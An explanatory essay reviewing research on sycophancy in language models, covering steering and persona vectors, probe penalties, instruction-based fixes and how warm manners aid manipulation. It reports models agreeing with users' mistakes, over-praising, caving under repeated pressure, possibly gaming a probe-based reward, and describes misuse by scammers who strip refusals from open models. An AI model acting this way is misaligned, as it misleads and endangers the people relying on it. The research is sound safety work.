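If a model represented warmth and agreement as a single trait, no choice of examples would fully separate them. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked inside several models for three behaviours: agreeing with a user who is wrong, agreeing with a user who is right, and praising the user. They mostly used simple sums and facts, and kept only questions that the model could answer correctly when nobody suggested an answer. A model that agrees with a user that 18 − 12 is 5 is therefore deferring, because it can answer 6 without a suggestion.

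To find the direction for a behaviour, they recorded the model's activations and calculated

w = average activations with the behaviour − average activations without it.

The direction w points from one set of examples towards the other, because whatever the sets have in common mostly cancels out. The researchers compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In the early layers of a Qwen model, the directions for agreeing with correct claims and agreeing with incorrect ones were almost identical, with a similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, before rising somewhat in later layers. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 to both in every layer.

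The model therefore seems to represent that it is agreeing before it represents whether the user is right. This is surprising because agreeing with a user who is right and agreeing with one who is wrong can look the same in the reply.

Two directions can differ without the model using them separately, so Vennemeyer and colleagues also used each one as a steering vector.

| Behaviour steered | Qwen 30B: change in that behaviour | Qwen 30B: largest change in another | Llama 8B: change in that behaviour | Llama 8B: largest change in another |
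|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing when the user is wrong | 16.6 | 1.0 | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Agreeing when the user is right | 8.7 | 0.4 | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The figures are percentage points, averaged over all the layers the researchers steered. Each vector mostly changed the behaviour it targeted, though the praise vector in the Llama model had a noticeable side effect. The separation was weaker on harder questions about popular myths, where steering wrong agreement affected that behaviour 4.5 times as much as the others.

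Stopping a model from praising users may not stop it from agreeing with their mistakes. Coirault (2026), in *IA : pourquoi les chatbots nous donnent-ils raison même quand nous avons tort ?*, reports that researchers have made chatbots less prone to calling every question excellent, but a model can drop the compliment and still accept a mistake in the question. Praise also remains common in recent models. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found excessive praise in 53.9% of GPT-5.4's replies on moral reasoning tasks and 67.7% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's.

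Praise isn't the same as warmth, because a nurse can be gentle without calling her patient brilliant. Vennemeyer and colleagues didn't look for a direction for gentleness. Kirk and colleagues' vector for acting like a friend raised sycophancy, but the pairs of replies used to make it may have differed in agreement as well as friendliness, so the result doesn't prove that friendliness and sycophancy are inseparable. A better test would use pairs that are equally honest and differ only in tone.

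### Turning a trait down

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues named directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits, such as sycophancy, "persona vectors". According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, a written description of the trait is enough to start the process of finding one. A program generates replies that show the trait and replies that don't, then subtracts the average activations of the second group from those of the first. A developer can weaken the trait by subtracting the resulting vector while the model is answering, or use the vector to monitor whether further training is making the trait stronger.

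A developer can also steer a model during training, by adding the flattery vector while the model learns from examples that are likely to teach flattery. The vector then supplies the flattery, so the model's own weights, the numbers that training adjusts, need to change less to produce it. Less flattery should remain once the developer removes the vector. Either kind of steering may also make the model somewhat less capable, since the added numbers can disturb whatever else the model represents at that layer. A developer has to test for this with questions that require knowledge and reasoning, and also check that the model still agrees with users who are right.

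A direction in a model's activations that reliably detects a trait may be less useful for controlling it. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) describes earlier work in which a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, could recognise sycophancy but was of limited use for steering the model. Probes can still help in training. CHAI's *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) reports on a method by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman that lowers the reward for replies in which a probe detects signs of sycophancy. As with any reward, a model might learn to avoid the penalty without becoming more honest.

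### Honest without turning cold

Developers can also instruct a model to put accuracy first. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested this on eight recent models with 500 invented situations. In each, a language model played a user who pressed for a particular answer over five messages. A typical user might suspect a colleague of missing a deadline on purpose and want help with a complaint.

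Sycophancy and failures of validation were scored separately. A model failed on sycophancy if, for example, it gave in to insistence without new evidence, or praised or blamed people more than the facts supported. It failed on validation if it ignored or distorted what the user had shared, or overrode the user's decisions. Saying that a missed deadline must be frustrating didn't count as sycophancy.

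With an ordinary instruction, between 26% and 64% of conversations failed on sycophancy, depending on the model. Seven of the eight models failed on validation in no more than 5.5% of cases. Grok 4.6, the least sycophantic model, was also the coldest, failing on validation in 26.4%. Telling the models to prioritise accuracy made all eight less sycophantic but also made most of them colder. Pulipaka and colleagues then wrote an instruction that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth, and tested it on four of the models. The table gives the failure rates for two of them.

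| Instruction | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophancy | Gemini 3.8 Flash: validation | GPT-6 Astra: sycophancy | GPT-6 Astra: validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

The combined instruction removed more than half of the sycophancy without making the models colder. It removed less than the accuracy instruction did, so some tension remains between being warm and avoiding sycophancy. Pulipaka and colleagues also adjusted the combined instruction's wording to do well on their own scoring rules, so it may do less well elsewhere.

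The failure rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers wrote two versions of each situation and preferred the one a DeepSeek model had failed. Of the sycophancy failures the judge cited, 94% came after the model's first reply, so a test with only one question would miss them. A model may at first tell the widow not to double her dose, then give in the third time she asks.

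Two other remedies keep the user's opinion away from the model's judgement. Isley and colleagues found that telling a model to be receptive could also make it more deferential. When they first anchored the model to its independent judgement, it became much more receptive without deferring more. In *Ask don't tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) reduced sycophancy by turning users' statements into questions before the model answered. "I think it's safe to take two" becomes "Is it safe to take two?", which gives the model no opinion to agree with.

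Both remedies are easier to apply than retraining, which hasn't yet produced a dependable fix. Pulipaka and colleagues cite work in which models became sycophantic even after researchers had carefully filtered the training data. Still, warmth and independence seem able to change separately. Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine models in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* and found that information about the user made the models more emotionally attuned, while its effect on their independence depended on the role they were playing.

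### An honest manner in the wrong hands

A model's agreement may be more convincing when it comes without flattery. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with a version of GPT-4o that was either complimentary or neutral in tone, and that either adopted the participant's opinion or kept presenting both sides.

| Tone | Adopted the user's opinion | Kept presenting both sides |
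|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

The figures are ratings of the chatbot's authenticity on a seven-point scale, and trust followed the same pattern. People seem to have been suspicious when the chatbot both complimented and agreed with them, but to have found agreement in a neutral tone sincere. The evidence is modest, since the conversations lasted about six minutes and participants barely noticed the difference in tone (they rated the two versions 4.97 and 4.81 for being complimentary). Still, it gives a manipulator a reason to prefer a model that isn't effusive.

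A manipulator can also succeed without agreeing with the target. When the widow says that her son distrusts the trading site, the scammer's model could answer, "He's right to be careful. Most of these sites are crooked, and I lost money on one myself before I found this one." The reply is attentive, doesn't flatter her, and concedes a point to her son, so a test for sycophancy would flag little in it. Isley and colleagues cite research linking receptiveness with greater persuasiveness, so teaching a model to disagree kindly may also make it better at talking people out of sensible doubts.

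The methods for reducing sycophancy can also increase it. Vennemeyer and colleagues warn that someone could make a model more flattering or deferential simply by adding their vectors instead of subtracting them. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, an earlier version of their paper on warmth, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) raised the possibility that bad actors could use empathetic models to exploit vulnerable people.

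Protecting users from a hidden aim requires addressing the aim itself. A model can refuse to pose as a human suitor or push an investment if its instructions reveal that this is the task. A company can disclose who is paying for the advice and what they want from it, which is more informative than an "AI" label. It can also forbid certain uses, such as selling financial products through a companion app, and close violators' accounts. None of this stops a criminal who runs an open model, because he can train away the refusals and won't disclose anything. He is limited only by safeguards he doesn't control, such as a bank's delay on a large transfer to a new account.
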